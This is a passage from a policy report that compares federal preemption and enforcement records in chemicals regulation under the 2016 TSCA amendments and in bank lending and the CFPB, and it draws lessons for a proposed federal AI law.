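The federal car-safety law also left California free to regulate how driving software handles construction zones, because NHTSA has no standard on the subject. If NHTSA adopted one, Waymo could argue that banning its cars from freeways over how they handle construction zones amounted to a state vehicle standard. California would answer that it was regulating the use of its roads, and a court would have to decide.

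## Chemicals: the 2016 law that traded state power for federal review

In the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act of 2016, Congress tried to settle in advance when a federal decision on a chemical overrides a state one. The act specifies when states must stop adopting new restrictions on a chemical and when they may start again. States lost some of their power and in return got a promise that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would review chemicals on a fixed schedule. The act is the closest federal law to the bargain that some members of Congress want for AI.

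### Five chemicals in forty years

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let EPA restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". But roughly 60,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market without review, and EPA had no deadline for examining them. A company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying EPA, unless EPA found a risk and acted. EPA made a formal decision on only about 20 percent of these notices, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023).

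The 1976 act also required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that gave adequate protection. After ten years of work, the agency banned most products containing asbestos in 1989. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because EPA had not properly weighed the costs and benefits of milder measures. After failing to justify a ban on asbestos, a well-known cause of cancer, EPA had little hope of justifying bans on more obscure chemicals. In the 40 years before the 2016 law, it used its power under the act to limit or ban only five existing chemicals, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Planning Risks EPA's Ability to Meet Toxic Substances Control Act* (2020).

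In the meantime, states passed their own laws on chemicals such as flame retardants in furniture and bisphenol A in baby bottles. The 1976 act rarely stopped them because it generally displaced state rules only after EPA had acted on a chemical.

### What each side gained

Chemical companies wanted one set of national rules, and some hoped that a credible federal review would reassure their customers. Health groups wanted reviews that EPA could not delay indefinitely. The 2016 law dropped the "least burdensome" test and told EPA to judge risk without considering cost. It also set deadlines and barred companies from making a new chemical until EPA had ruled on it. States kept their older laws and could avoid the new preemption in some cases.

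Preemption was one of the hardest parts to negotiate. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption in Proposed Amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2015) compares the competing bills. The Senate bill would have blocked new state restrictions while EPA assessed a chemical, possibly for several years, and another bill would have removed the preemption clause. The final law included a pause on new state restrictions that ends when EPA's deadline passes. The House approved the law 403 to 12.

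### How the preemption works

The rules are in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, and for a typical high-priority chemical they work like this:

1. States keep restrictions they placed on specific chemicals before April 22, 2016. They also keep anything they do under a state law that was in effect on August 31, 2003, which protects California's Proposition 65 and its cancer warnings.
2. EPA designates a chemical as high priority and has six months to publish the scope of its evaluation, meaning the uses and hazards it will examine. States can still adopt new restrictions during these months, as the law firm Keller and Heckman points out.
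3. Once EPA publishes the scope, states may not adopt new restrictions on the uses it covers. They can still enforce the ones they have.
4. The pause ends when EPA publishes its evaluation or when the deadline for the evaluation passes, whichever comes first. EPA has three years from the start, plus a possible six-month extension.
5. If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it normally has two years to issue a final rule. States may adopt restrictions while they wait.
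6. The final federal action displaces state restrictions on the same uses and hazards, apart from those that step 1 protects. A formal finding that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk also displaces them.

A state can ask to be exempt from the pause. If EPA does not answer within 110 days, the exemption takes effect automatically ten days later. Exemptions from a final federal action are much harder to get, because the state must show "compelling conditions" and EPA's failure to answer does not count as approval.

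States may also copy a federal requirement into their own law and enforce it, with penalties no higher than EPA's. If EPA stopped enforcing a ban, a state could enforce an identical one. This protects well against a lapse in federal enforcement, but it doesn't help a state that considers the federal rule too weak.

The savings clause for lawsuits is clearer than the one in the car-safety law. It preserves injury claims under any legal theory and provides that EPA's findings do not decide such a case for either side, so a company would struggle to repeat Honda's argument from *Geier*.

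### Twenty missed deadlines

The Washington State Department of Health's *Pre-emption question* (2025) explains that the pause did not apply to the first ten chemicals EPA reviewed. Its first real test came with 20 high-priority chemicals that EPA began to evaluate in December 2019. The agency published the scopes of these evaluations in August 2020, two months late, and completed none of the evaluations by the final deadline of June 2023. The first, of the flame retardant TCEP, came out in September 2024.

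The pause therefore ended for all 20 chemicals after at most 34 months. A missed deadline was enough to end it, without anyone having to prove in court that EPA was understaffed or acting in bad faith.

A state still needed toxicologists and lawyers to use this freedom, and the chance that a later federal rule might displace its work would discourage a legislature. The deadline also applies only to speed, so the EPA would displace state law if it rushed out a poor evaluation finding no unreasonable risk, but not if it did careful work too slowly.

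### Late reviews and missing staff

GAO compared EPA's work with the main deadlines in the law:

| Task | Deadline | Result by GAO's February 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes for the first ten chemicals | June 2017 | All ten on time |
| Evaluations of the first ten | June 2020, with extension | One on time, nine late by two to seven months |
| Proposed rules for the first ten | June 2021 to January 2022 | One, four months late |
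| Final rules for the first ten | June 2022 to January 2023 | None |
| Reviews of new chemicals | 90 days | Typically under 10 percent on time |

EPA disputes the last row, saying that nearly all the companies agreed to suspend the clock, so it did not miss those deadlines. But a company that refuses is unlikely to be treated better, and suspending the clock does not shorten the wait. About a tenth of the new chemicals submitted in 2018 were still under review in May 2022.

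Delay can harm safety as well as business, because some new chemicals would replace more dangerous old ones. In a later GAO audit, 16 of 19 manufacturers reported delays that affected their businesses, according to Manufacturing Dive.

EPA mainly blamed a lack of money and people. Its chemicals office had the equivalent of 305 full-time staff in fiscal 2022 and estimated that it needed 374. In June 2022 the division that reviews new chemicals had two human health assessors for hundreds of submissions a year. According to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*, officials under President Biden complained that the previous administration had never asked Congress for extra money. GAO's figures broadly support that complaint, since budget requests stayed between about $59 million and $69 million from fiscal 2018 through 2021 despite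 the new duties.

The auditors thought EPA had also planned badly. The inspector general warned in 2020 that the agency would miss more deadlines because it had not worked out what staff it needed. GAO found that an assessment of missing skills was out of date within two years. Congress had let the office hire up to 25 scientists outside the usual civil service rules, but the office hired none in the first year because it was still completing the paperwork. EPA's 2024 draft plan to speed up new-chemical reviews did not identify the resources it would take, according to GAO's *EPA’s New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed*.

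To help fund the program, the 2016 law let EPA charge companies up to 25 percent of the program's costs, but EPA said its first fee rule raised only about 13 percent of a cost estimate that was itself "artificially low". The nuclear industry, by contrast, pays most of its regulator's costs.

### Conclusions that changed with the president

The first Trump administration evaluated each use of a chemical separately and generally assumed that workers wore protective equipment. In June 2021 the Biden administration dropped that assumption and began issuing one finding for each chemical as a whole. It argued that some employers broke the rules on equipment and that the rules didn't cover some workers, such as the self-employed.

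Dropping the assumption about equipment changed some of EPA's conclusions for eight of the first ten chemicals. EPA also withdrew its earlier findings that particular uses were safe enough. Those findings could displace state law, so withdrawing them affected what states could regulate. Officials told GAO that reopening the evaluations had delayed the rules.

Decisions on new chemicals also varied widely. GAO's data imply that 86 percent of the reviews EPA completed in 2017 ended with the chemical allowed on the market only under restrictions, compared with 18 percent in 2019 and 56 percent in 2021. The figures do not isolate the effect of politics, because the chemicals differed from year to year and EPA changed how it handled uses that companies had not proposed. But the drop from 2017 to 2019 came within a single administration, which suggests that a policy change inside an agency can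 matter as much as an election.

In September 2025 the second Trump administration proposed returning to separate findings for each use. By then the dispute had reached the Fifth Circuit, the court that had struck down the asbestos ban.

### The methylene chloride ruling

Methylene chloride is a solvent in paint strippers and degreasers, and its fumes have killed workers. EPA's 2024 rule banned 40 of its 53 uses and set strict limits on the rest. On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out the whole rule in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. The court held that EPA must assess each use separately and lacked evidence for assuming workers wore no protective equipment (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*).

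EPA chose not to defend some of the policies in its own rule, and judges asked about them at oral argument in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025). A group of states led by the New York Attorney General (2025) had filed a brief supporting the rule, but states can't supply the technical record that a federal agency compiles.

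The court's objections to the method had substance. The 2016 law requires "substantial evidence", a stricter test than agencies usually face (Bergeson, 2026, *The East Fork Decision*). Yet even with the use-by-use method, the first Trump administration found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53 uses (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). More than six years after that evaluation, the restrictions meant to address most of those risks are gone.

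States can presumably regulate those uses again, because federal preemption of their restrictions depends on a final rule. They may have to act on other chemicals too if more federal rules are undone. In August 2026, states filed another brief defending EPA's rule on trichloroethylene, a solvent that causes cancer (California Attorney General, 2026).

### Staff, fees and Congress since 2025

EPA announced in July 2025 that its workforce had fallen from 16,155 in January to 12,448, a cut of 23 percent. But that spring it had said it would add more than 130 scientists and other specialists to its chemicals office, partly to clear a backlog of over 500 new chemicals. The move may speed up reviews that companies want, but it doesn't show that EPA will restrict older chemicals faster. According to the National Law Review, the inspector general still listed a shortage of resources and inefficient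 reviews among the challenges for fiscal 2026.

The authority to charge fees was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Congress had not renewed it by mid-November, but Aidala thought Congress still could before the session ended (*The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026). When fee authority is expiring, companies have a chance to ask for other changes in return for its renewal. Over the summer, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). Aidala expects no substantial rewrite of the law before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

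Companies have also received more time to report on PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals". In August the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to undo another delay in the reporting deadline. Borst (2026), in *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*, reports that only one Republican supported the attempt.

### How often agencies meet deadlines

EPA's record on chemicals is fairly typical. A 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute found that the agency had met only about 14 percent of the deadlines Congress set in environmental laws. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, required several large, experienced agencies to write hundreds of rules. By July 2013, 279 of its deadlines had passed, and the agencies had missed about 62 percent of them, by the law firm Davis Polk's count.

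If each of the three AI rules due within 180 days under the FRONTIER Act had the same 38 percent chance of being on time, independently of the others, the chance of all three being on time would be about 5.5 percent (0.38³ ≈ 0.055). That is a little too low, because an office that finishes one rule on time will probably finish the others on time too. But 38 percent may be too high for these rules, because the Dodd-Frank agencies already had staff and most of their deadlines were longer than 180 days.

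EPA's start in 2016 is a closer comparison. The new law required one rule on how to choose chemicals for evaluation and another on how to evaluate them. EPA issued both on time, along with a third on its inventory of chemicals, exactly one year after enactment. But EPA had an established office of about 300 people, and the FRONTIER Act would allow only half that time. A court later found that one of the rules wrongly excluded old uses, such as asbestos insulation already in buildings, and EPA had to do a second asbestos evaluation.

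A deadline works better when somebody can enforce it. A court-approved settlement required EPA to finish that second evaluation by December 1, 2024, and the agency finished a few days early. But lawsuits seeking faster action can fail. In May 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed one from two environmental groups over PFAS leaching from plastic barrels (Borst, 2026, *DC Circuit dismisses case for fast-tracked PFAS review*).

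Tight deadlines can also make staff less careful. EPA's inspector general investigated complaints that managers had pressed reviewers of new chemicals to put deadlines ahead of possible risks.

### What the law achieved

EPA evaluated the first ten chemicals by January 2021 and found that every one posed an unreasonable risk. In 2024 it issued final rules on five of them, as many chemicals as it had restricted in the previous 40 years. One rule, issued 35 years after EPA's first attempt, banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States. Even without the methylene chloride rule, EPA has done far more under the 2016 law than it did under the old one.

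Reviews of new chemicals also improved, despite the delays. EPA must now rule on every new chemical, so a shortage of reviewers delays new products instead of letting them reach the market unchecked. But existing chemicals, nearly all of the roughly 42,000 in active use, stay on sale while EPA works through its list.

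## Lending: bank preemption and the consumer bureau

The 2016 chemicals law lets states regulate again when EPA misses a deadline. Banking law had no such provision in 2004, when a federal agency issued a rule exempting about 2,000 banks from state limits on predatory lending. House prices began to fall two years later, and millions of borrowers eventually lost their homes. Congress then created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and let states enforce federal law alongside it, but the bureau stopped most of its work in 2025.

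### The 2004 rule

An American bank can get its charter from a state or from the federal government. Banks with federal charters, called national banks, answer to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury Department. By the end of 2007, thirty states had laws against predatory lending, according to White, Reid and colleagues' *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis*.

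Many of these laws limited prepayment penalties, which are fees for paying off a loan early. On a $200,000 mortgage at 8 percent interest, a penalty of six months' interest is about $8,000, enough to keep some people in a bad loan. Some laws also restricted negative amortization, in which the monthly payment doesn't cover the interest, so the debt grows.

In January 2004 the OCC (2004) exempted national banks from any state law that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" their use of federal powers, including lending. States could no longer restrict the terms of a national bank's loans or ban particular products. State laws against discrimination still applied, as OCC officials told Congress that year.

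In a companion rule, the OCC claimed that only it could oversee national banks, so states could no longer enforce even the state laws that still applied to those banks. In 2005 New York's attorney general asked several banks for data on possible racial discrimination in mortgage lending, and the OCC and a bank association sued to stop him. In 2009, after the housing market had collapsed, the Supreme Court held in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* that a state may sue a national bank to enforce a valid state law, but may not demand the bank's records outside a lawsuit.

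The OCC argued that the rules would let national banks plan "with predictability" and operate efficiently. A bank lending nationwide would otherwise have to adapt its mortgages to dozens of state laws. The agency also wanted national banks to have the same freedom as federal thrifts, savings institutions whose own regulator had preempted state lending laws in 1996. It replaced the state limits with a ban on loans that relied mainly on the value of the home, without regard to whether the borrower could repay. This standard was much more general than many of the state laws it displaced. State regulators and consumer advocates objected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption of State Law for National Banks and Their Subsidiaries*.

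The OCC also had a financial reason to make its charter attractive. It gets almost all its money from fees on the banks it supervises, and those banks can switch to state charters. Nuclear plants also pay for their regulator, but they can't switch to another. John Hawke, who ran the OCC, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2002 that freedom from state law was an advantage of the national charter and that he was not ashamed to promote it. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both moved their main American banks to national charters in 2004. The rule was probably not their only reason, since JPMorgan was merging with a national bank that year.

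In 2000 the OCC made Providian, a credit card bank, pay customers at least $300 million, but it took few public actions against large national banks over mortgages during the boom. Its officials said their examiners usually fixed problems in private. That may be true, but it is hard to check because bank examinations are confidential.

### What happened to national banks' loans

The rule created something close to an experiment because it freed national banks from strict state laws that independent mortgage companies still had to obey. In states without such laws, it changed little for any lender. Researchers can therefore estimate the rule's effect by measuring how much more national banks' lending changed than other lenders' did in strict states, then subtracting the same gap in the other states.

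Suppose, with invented numbers, that defaults rose by 6 percentage points on national banks' loans and 4 points on other lenders' loans in strict states, and by 5 points for both groups elsewhere. The estimated effect of the rule would be the 2-point gap in strict states minus the zero gap elsewhere, or 2 points. The subtraction removes anything that affected all lenders equally, such as falling house prices.

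In *The Preemption Effect*, Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010) used the differences between state laws and between types of lender in this way, and found that default risk rose more at the lenders the federal government had freed from state law. They later published it in a peer-reviewed policy journal.

*Partial deregulation and competition*, by Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, found a similar pattern in loan terms. After the rule, national banks in states with predatory lending laws made significantly more loans with prepayment penalties than national banks in other states. A 2015 draft, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, also found an increase in negative amortization. This evidence is persuasive because prepayment penalties are the kind of term that the state laws had limited.

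The rule also raised annual lending, by about 11 percent according to *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2015). In states with predatory lending laws, the paper compared counties where national banks had a very large market share with counties where they had a very small one. It links the extra credit to a local boom followed by a bust, though some of the loans surely helped people buy homes they could afford.

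These comparisons are limited because national banks were not a random sample of lenders, and some lenders became national banks in the year of the rule. States with strict laws may also have had different housing markets, and a lender already planning to expand into riskier loans would look like one that the rule had changed. Still, the rule probably made national banks' lending riskier where it displaced strict state laws, since studies of defaults and studies of loan terms both support that conclusion.

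### The lenders outside the rule

*Allowing National Banks to Ignore State Lending Laws Encouraged Risky Lending*, a critical account from the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, reports that national banks' share of subprime lending (loans to people with weak credit) rose from 9 to 20 percent between 2004 and 2007 in the states that had been strictest with those banks. Other lenders still made 80 percent of the subprime loans there, so it doesn't follow that the rule caused the foreclosure crisis.

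Many of those lenders were independent mortgage companies, such as New Century and Ameriquest, which remained under state law throughout. Attorneys general from 49 states won a $325 million settlement from Ameriquest, but only in January 2006, when the boom was nearly over. So states had power over some of the most reckless lenders but were too slow to stop them. The Heritage Foundation (2017) goes further, arguing that deregulation was not to blame and that government policies distorted the decisions of lenders and borrowers.

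Some of the other lenders were thrifts. The 2004 rule did not cover them, but they had been exempt from many state lending laws since 1996, so the rule accounts for only part of the effect of federal preemption. Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, paid 12 to 15 percent of its regulator's budget. Countrywide, one of the country's biggest mortgage lenders, left the OCC for the thrift regulator in 2007.

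Competition also spread the rule's effects to companies it did not cover. Di Maggio and colleagues found that in markets where national banks had a large share, competing lenders began making more loans that delayed repayment, a feature the state laws had not restricted. A state might have kept its rules for the independent companies and still seen their lending get worse, because they were losing customers to banks it could not regulate.

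### A new bureau with the states behind it

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the thrift regulator and gave the CFPB authority over most federal consumer finance law. The bureau writes rules, examines companies and can take them to court. It supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size, so mortgage companies that were not banks could no longer avoid federal examination.

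Congress also reversed much of the 2004 rule. A state law is not preempted merely because it protects consumers better than the bureau's rules do. The OCC can usually set aside a state consumer finance law for national banks only if the law discriminates against them or "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers. The states had earned some of this trust, since according to DeBold the new federal mortgage standards mostly repeated protections that many states already had.

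State attorneys general can also enforce the federal law. They can sue most companies for unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and can sue national banks for breaking the bureau's regulations. They normally have to notify the bureau first, which can join the case but cannot forbid it. Because the statute grants this power directly, states do not need the regulator to set up an opt-in system, as they would under the FRONTIER Act.

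The Federal Reserve funds the bureau. Each year the director decides how much the bureau needs, up to a cap that Congress first set at 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, with adjustments. Congress wanted to keep lenders from persuading it to underfund the bureau in the annual budget. Payday lenders challenged the arrangement, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

*Trump Has Sidelined the CFPB. Warren is Fighting Back* (Senate Banking Democrats, 2026) reports that the bureau had returned more than $21 billion to consumers by December 2024. That is about $1.6 billion a year since the bureau opened in 2011, or twice its 2024 spending cap. The total is the bureau's own count and includes canceled debts as well as cash. It leaves out companies' compliance costs, some of which they presumably passed on to customers, and any harm they avoided causing because they expected an examination.

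The Wells Fargo scandal shows how federal and local enforcement could work together. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2013 that the bank's employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, were opening accounts customers had not asked for. The Los Angeles city attorney sued in 2015. The bureau and the OCC, which had supervised the bank throughout, joined him in a $185 million settlement in 2016. In 2022 the bureau made Wells Fargo pay $3.7 billion over other abuses, far more than a city could have hoped to win.

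### The case against the bureau

The bureau's critics thought it had too much power and answered to too few people. It had one director instead of a bipartisan commission, and Congress could not use the annual budget to restrain it. In the *Semi-Annual Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, acting director Russell Vought described the bureau as an "over-bloated behemoth" that raised costs for consumers and reduced their choices.

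One of the critics' main examples is Townstone, a small Chicago mortgage company. The bureau sued it in 2020, partly over remarks on its radio show that might have discouraged Black people from applying for loans. Townstone settled for $105,000 in 2024. The following year the bureau's new leaders called the case an abuse and asked the judge to undo the settlement, but he refused. Critics can reasonably worry about a powerful agency pursuing a small company over its owner's remarks on the radio, but Banking Dive points out that the case began under a director whom President Trump had appointed.

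The charge that the bureau is bloated is harder to support. Its budget grew quickly while it was hiring its first staff. But between 2014 and 2024, it grew at a rate generally comparable to the budgets of larger financial regulators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget*.

The complaint about accountability is stronger. Voters who disliked the bureau's rules could not get Congress to cut its budget without passing a new law. But in 2020 the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the director at will, which made the bureau accountable to the president and allowed one appointee to redirect all of it.

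### Ten days in February

President Trump replaced the bureau's director at the end of January 2025. The Federal Reserve's inspector general, who also covers the bureau, reconstructs what followed in *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026). On February 3 the first acting director, the Treasury secretary, halted enforcement. Vought, who was also the White House budget director, took over on February 7. He stopped examinations the next day and told employees on February 10 not to do any work without approval.

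The orders paused 274 examinations and 80 investigations. In one two-week pay period, employees recorded 115,726 hours of paid leave, equivalent to about 1,447 full-time employees on leave for the whole period. The bureau also moved to cancel nearly all of its 525 contracts, including the one for its complaint database. For more than two weeks, consumer complaints did not reach the companies involved. The staff who would have noticed were under orders not to work, so they discovered the problem only in March.

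In April the bureau sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 of its 1,623 employees. A federal judge suspended the notices the next day.

The bureau resumed some work, with new plans to concentrate on clear fraud with identifiable victims, especially service members and veterans, and to cut supervision by half. Examiners must now read a "humility pledge" to each company before examining it. Cara Petersen, the bureau's acting head of enforcement, resigned in June. In a message quoted by the Economic Policy Institute, she wrote that the leadership had "no intention to enforce the law in any meaningful way".

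GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026, gives the fullest account of the results. The bureau closed 83 percent of its open examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It told GAO that these examinations and cases did not fit its new priorities, which aimed to reduce the burden on companies and respect the limits of its authority. The table adds figures from the Federal Reserve OIG and National Mortgage News' *It's all on the line for the CFPB in 2026*. The staff numbers are estimates based on GAO's percentages.

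| | Before the reversal | After |
|---|---|---|
| New enforcement cases | 8 to 56 a year | 1 since the new priorities |
| Examinations | 200 completed in 2024 | 64 planned for 2026 |
| Staff | About 1,720 in January 2025 | About 1,040 in July 2026 |
| Staff travel per month | About $500,000 | About $2,500 (March to September 2025) |
| Maximum annual funding | $785 million (fiscal 2024) | $446 million (fiscal 2025) |

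One new case is far below even the bureau's quietest earlier year, which suggests that it has largely stopped using its powers, although a new administration is entitled to different priorities and fewer cases could mean better-chosen ones. The bureau also didn't answer GAO's questions about trends in supervision. In August 2026 it announced that it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*, so outsiders now have less information.

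### What the courts protected

Judges repeatedly stopped the administration from dismantling the bureau. They made the administration reinstate the 182 probationary and temporary employees it had fired and barred mass layoffs while the case went on. In March 2026 the administration proposed a smaller cut. The inspector general counts it as 618 jobs and GAO as 1,152, apparently because GAO starts from the staff of early 2025. Either way, roughly 560 people would remain. *Trump Administration Concocts New Plan to Disable CFPB*, by the consumer law group NCLC, reports that the plan would eliminate 85 percent of supervision positions and 80 percent of the enforcement staff.

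An appeals court blocked the bureau from using that plan immediately in June. In July the bureau and its employees' union agreed to pause the dispute until the Senate confirms a director or until January 4, 2027, whichever comes first. The president's nominee, Brian Johnson, is a former deputy director of the bureau and an executive at Capital One, a bank the bureau sued in January 2025. The Senate Banking Committee approved him 13 to 11 in September, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026).

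In July 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act cut the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 percent to 6.5 percent. Vought was not asking the Fed even for the lower amount. The law requires the Fed to pay the bureau from the Fed's "combined earnings", and in November he argued that there were none because the Fed had been losing money. The bureau had $115 million in general reserves at the end of September, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). At its average spending of about $42 million a month, that would have lasted less than three months.

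The bureau's independent funding had protected it from Congress, but the statute set a maximum for that funding and no minimum, and nobody had planned for a director who did not want the money. A coalition of 22 attorneys general sued in December 2025, and in September 2026 a federal court ruled that the bureau must remain lawfully funded (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*, 2026).

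Courts could preserve the staff and the money but could not make the bureau use them. From January 2025 through January 2026, it spent $483.9 million on salaries and benefits, while many of its examiners had few examinations to conduct. The Dodd-Frank Act requires some specific functions, such as a system for handling complaints, and the bureau had to restart those. But the act sets no minimum number of examinations or investigations, unlike the law that requires the accounting board to inspect every large audit firm each year. In *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits*, Covington & Burling lawyers Mogilnicki, Patterson and Stein (2026) predicted in January 2026 that if the bureau's leaders wanted it to do only the bare legal minimum, they could manage that "with or without a large budget and staff".

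A later director could reverse much but not all of this. The bureau dropped several of its largest lawsuits in a way that bars it from filing the same claims again. It also released some companies early from settlements that had required them to change their practices (Fischer 2026, *The Trump Administration's Attack on Consumers in Five Facts*). Experienced examiners who have found other jobs may not come back.

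### How far the states have filled the gap

New York took up two of the abandoned cases. The bureau had accused Capital One of cheating savers out of more than $2 billion in interest by keeping them in an account that paid far less than a newer, similarly named one. It dropped the suit in February 2025, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, filed her own in May. The bureau also dropped a case over fraud on Zelle, a payment network owned by large banks, and James sued the network's operator that August.

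These suits show that a state can act within months when a federal agency has already done much of the investigating. Starting from nothing is harder. The bureau found many violations by sending examiners into companies, and states generally cannot examine national banks. Once attorneys general have used up the bureau's old files, they will depend more on complaints, journalists and whistleblowers when they pursue the largest banks.

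The bureau has also made cooperation with states harder. It stopped taking part in examinations with groups of states and withdrew from joint enforcement. It plans to pay less attention to companies where states have "ample authority", but GAO found that it had not defined the phrase or identified the companies, so state regulators can't tell which lenders federal examiners have stopped watching. In May 2025 the bureau also withdrew guidance that had encouraged states to enforce the federal law, though states still have the power to do so because it comes from the statute.

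States have begun to give themselves more authority. New York expanded its consumer law in December 2025 to cover unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones. *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure* (Wolak, 2026) reported in July that states were expanding enforcement. But there seems to be no national count of the cases they have brought in the bureau's place, and attorneys general usually pay for such cases from general budgets, which makes the spending hard to trace.

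The maximum the bureau could spend fell by $339 million between 2024 and 2025. If the 22 jurisdictions in the funding lawsuit split that sum equally to replace it, each would need another $15 million a year. California or New York could find that fairly easily, but in Vermont, which has about 650,000 people, it would come to $23 per resident. Even with the money, states would each have to hire specialists whom the bureau could employ once for the whole country.

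The protection would also be uneven. A borrower in a state that doesn't pursue a lender may get nothing, even if the lender had to repay New York customers it treated the same way. All 22 attorneys general in that lawsuit are Democrats, though attorneys general in other states also bring consumer cases, and a settlement with a national company sometimes covers customers everywhere.

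## What the cases share and where AI differs

Of the regulators in the six precedents, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) came closest to stopping work altogether. The others kept working but overlooked evidence, trusted a company too much or fell behind schedule. The table's lending column covers both the CFPB and the OCC, which wrote the 2004 rule.

| | Auditing | Aircraft | Nuclear | Cars | Chemicals | Lending |
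|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Levy on public companies and brokers | Congress | Mostly industry fees, which Congress appropriates | Congress | Congress, plus some fees | Bank fees (OCC); Federal Reserve, up to a cap (CFPB) |
| Who does the checking | Private auditors, whose work federal inspectors sample | Largely the manufacturer's employees | Federal inspectors at each plant | Carmakers, then federal defect investigators | Federal scientists | Federal examiners |
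| Power to stop a product | Can bar auditors | Can ground planes and withhold certificates | Can close a plant | Can order a recall | Can ban a chemical | Can ban or sue over abusive practices |
| What states may still do | License accountants | Hear damages suits, but not certify planes | Hear damages suits and regulate plant economics | License drivers, control roads, hear some suits | Keep older limits; add new ones when EPA is late | Enforce federal law and pass many stricter ones |
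| Main failure | KPMG used stolen inspection lists | FAA approved the 737 MAX | NRC missed corrosion at Davis-Besse | NHTSA missed GM's ignition switch | EPA missed most of its deadlines | OCC displaced state limits; CFPB later lapsed |
| How it came to light | KPMG staff reported it | Two crashes | The owner found the hole | A victim's family sued | Government auditors counted | Foreclosures; later, court filings and audits |
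| What followed | Fines, then new leaders and a smaller budget | A stricter law, then renewed delegation | A record fine; since 2025, a rewrite of the rules | Recalls, penalties and more staff | Several new rules, one of which a court struck down | A new bureau, then court fights over its survival |

### Patterns and exceptions

Congress usually strengthened enforcement after a disaster. Enron's collapse led to the accounting board, the MAX crashes to the 2020 certification law, and the foreclosure crisis to the CFPB. But no single disaster led to the NRC, which grew out of a conflict of interest that Congress had examined in hearings. The 2016 chemicals law came from a bargain between companies that wanted uniform rules and health groups that wanted reviews that worked. The chemicals law is the more hopeful example for AI, because AI companies also want uniform rules.

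All six areas have seen some loosening since 2025, or an attempt at it. Nearly all of this happened under one president, so as evidence that oversight decays, it is closer to one observation than six. Older examples are more informative because they occurred under presidents of both parties. The NRC began matching its inspections to plants' grades in 2000, the OCC displaced state lending laws in 2004, and the FAA expanded delegation in 2005. Facebook's privacy order, by contrast, became stricter, and the FAA at least gathered good evidence before it gave Boeing back its authority.

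Outsiders exposed several of the worst failures. An engineer working for a family's lawyers found GM's faulty switch, and journalists uncovered the Cambridge Analytica transfer and the sham accounts at Wells Fargo. But people inside the companies found the problems at KPMG and Davis-Besse.

In most of the cases, though, someone on the regulator's side already had the evidence. NHTSA had the complaints, NRC inspectors had seen signs of a leak, the FTC had an unredacted warning about Facebook, and Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew how slowly a test pilot had reacted. More reporting would have helped little without people who could interpret the reports and had a duty to pass them on. KPMG is the exception here too, because it doctored the files that inspectors read.

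None of the special funding arrangements in the table protected a regulator from its own leaders. The accounting board, the NRC and the CFPB have all lost staff since 2025.

### Enforcement that worked

These precedents show how enforcement fails, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails. Investigators write long reports about crashes and bankruptcies but not about the accidents that inspectors prevented, partly because no one can identify those accidents.

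Studies with a comparison group can avoid this problem. California's workplace safety regulator chooses some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a House committee that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings, though about 800 workplaces may be too few to detect a small effect.

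A federal trial of workplace inspections supports the same conclusion. The program targeted sites whose injury rates were typically two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), by the same three researchers, reported that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a 9 percent reduction.

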